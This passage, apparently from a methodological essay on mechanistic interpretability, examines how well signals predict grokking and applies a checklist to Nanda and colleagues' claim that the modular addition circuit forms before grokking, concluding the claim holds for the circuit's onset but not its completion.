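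Results on grokking were less encouraging. One of Howe's spectral signals seemed to predict grokking 34,200 steps in advance, but it failed on new runs because it mostly detected the experimental intervention. The geometric study runs a similar risk where it compares grokking runs with runs without weight decay, since a signal could separate the two groups by responding to weight decay alone. Controls that have weight decay but still fail to grok would rule this out.

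### A checklist applied to one claim

Nanda and colleagues write that the modular addition circuit forms well before grokking. The checks give:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the order hold with a continuous score? | Only partly. Test accuracy is about one half at epoch 9,400, but test loss has begun to fall by epoch 2,390. |
| Does it hold at other cut-offs? | No. The circuit fraction passes 0.1 before epoch 9,400 and 0.9 after it. |
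| Could the measure miss an earlier circuit? | Yes, if that circuit didn't use frequencies. Checking all 56 frequencies gave similar curves to checking the final five. |
| Does it hold for other seeds? | The phases came in the same order in all five runs, but the circuit fraction comes from one run. |
| Do the ablations have controls? | Yes. Removing any other frequency from the finished network did no harm. |
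| Does the measure predict the step? | No, and Nanda and colleagues don't claim that it does. |

A reader can accept the claim for the start of the circuit's growth, but not for its completion.
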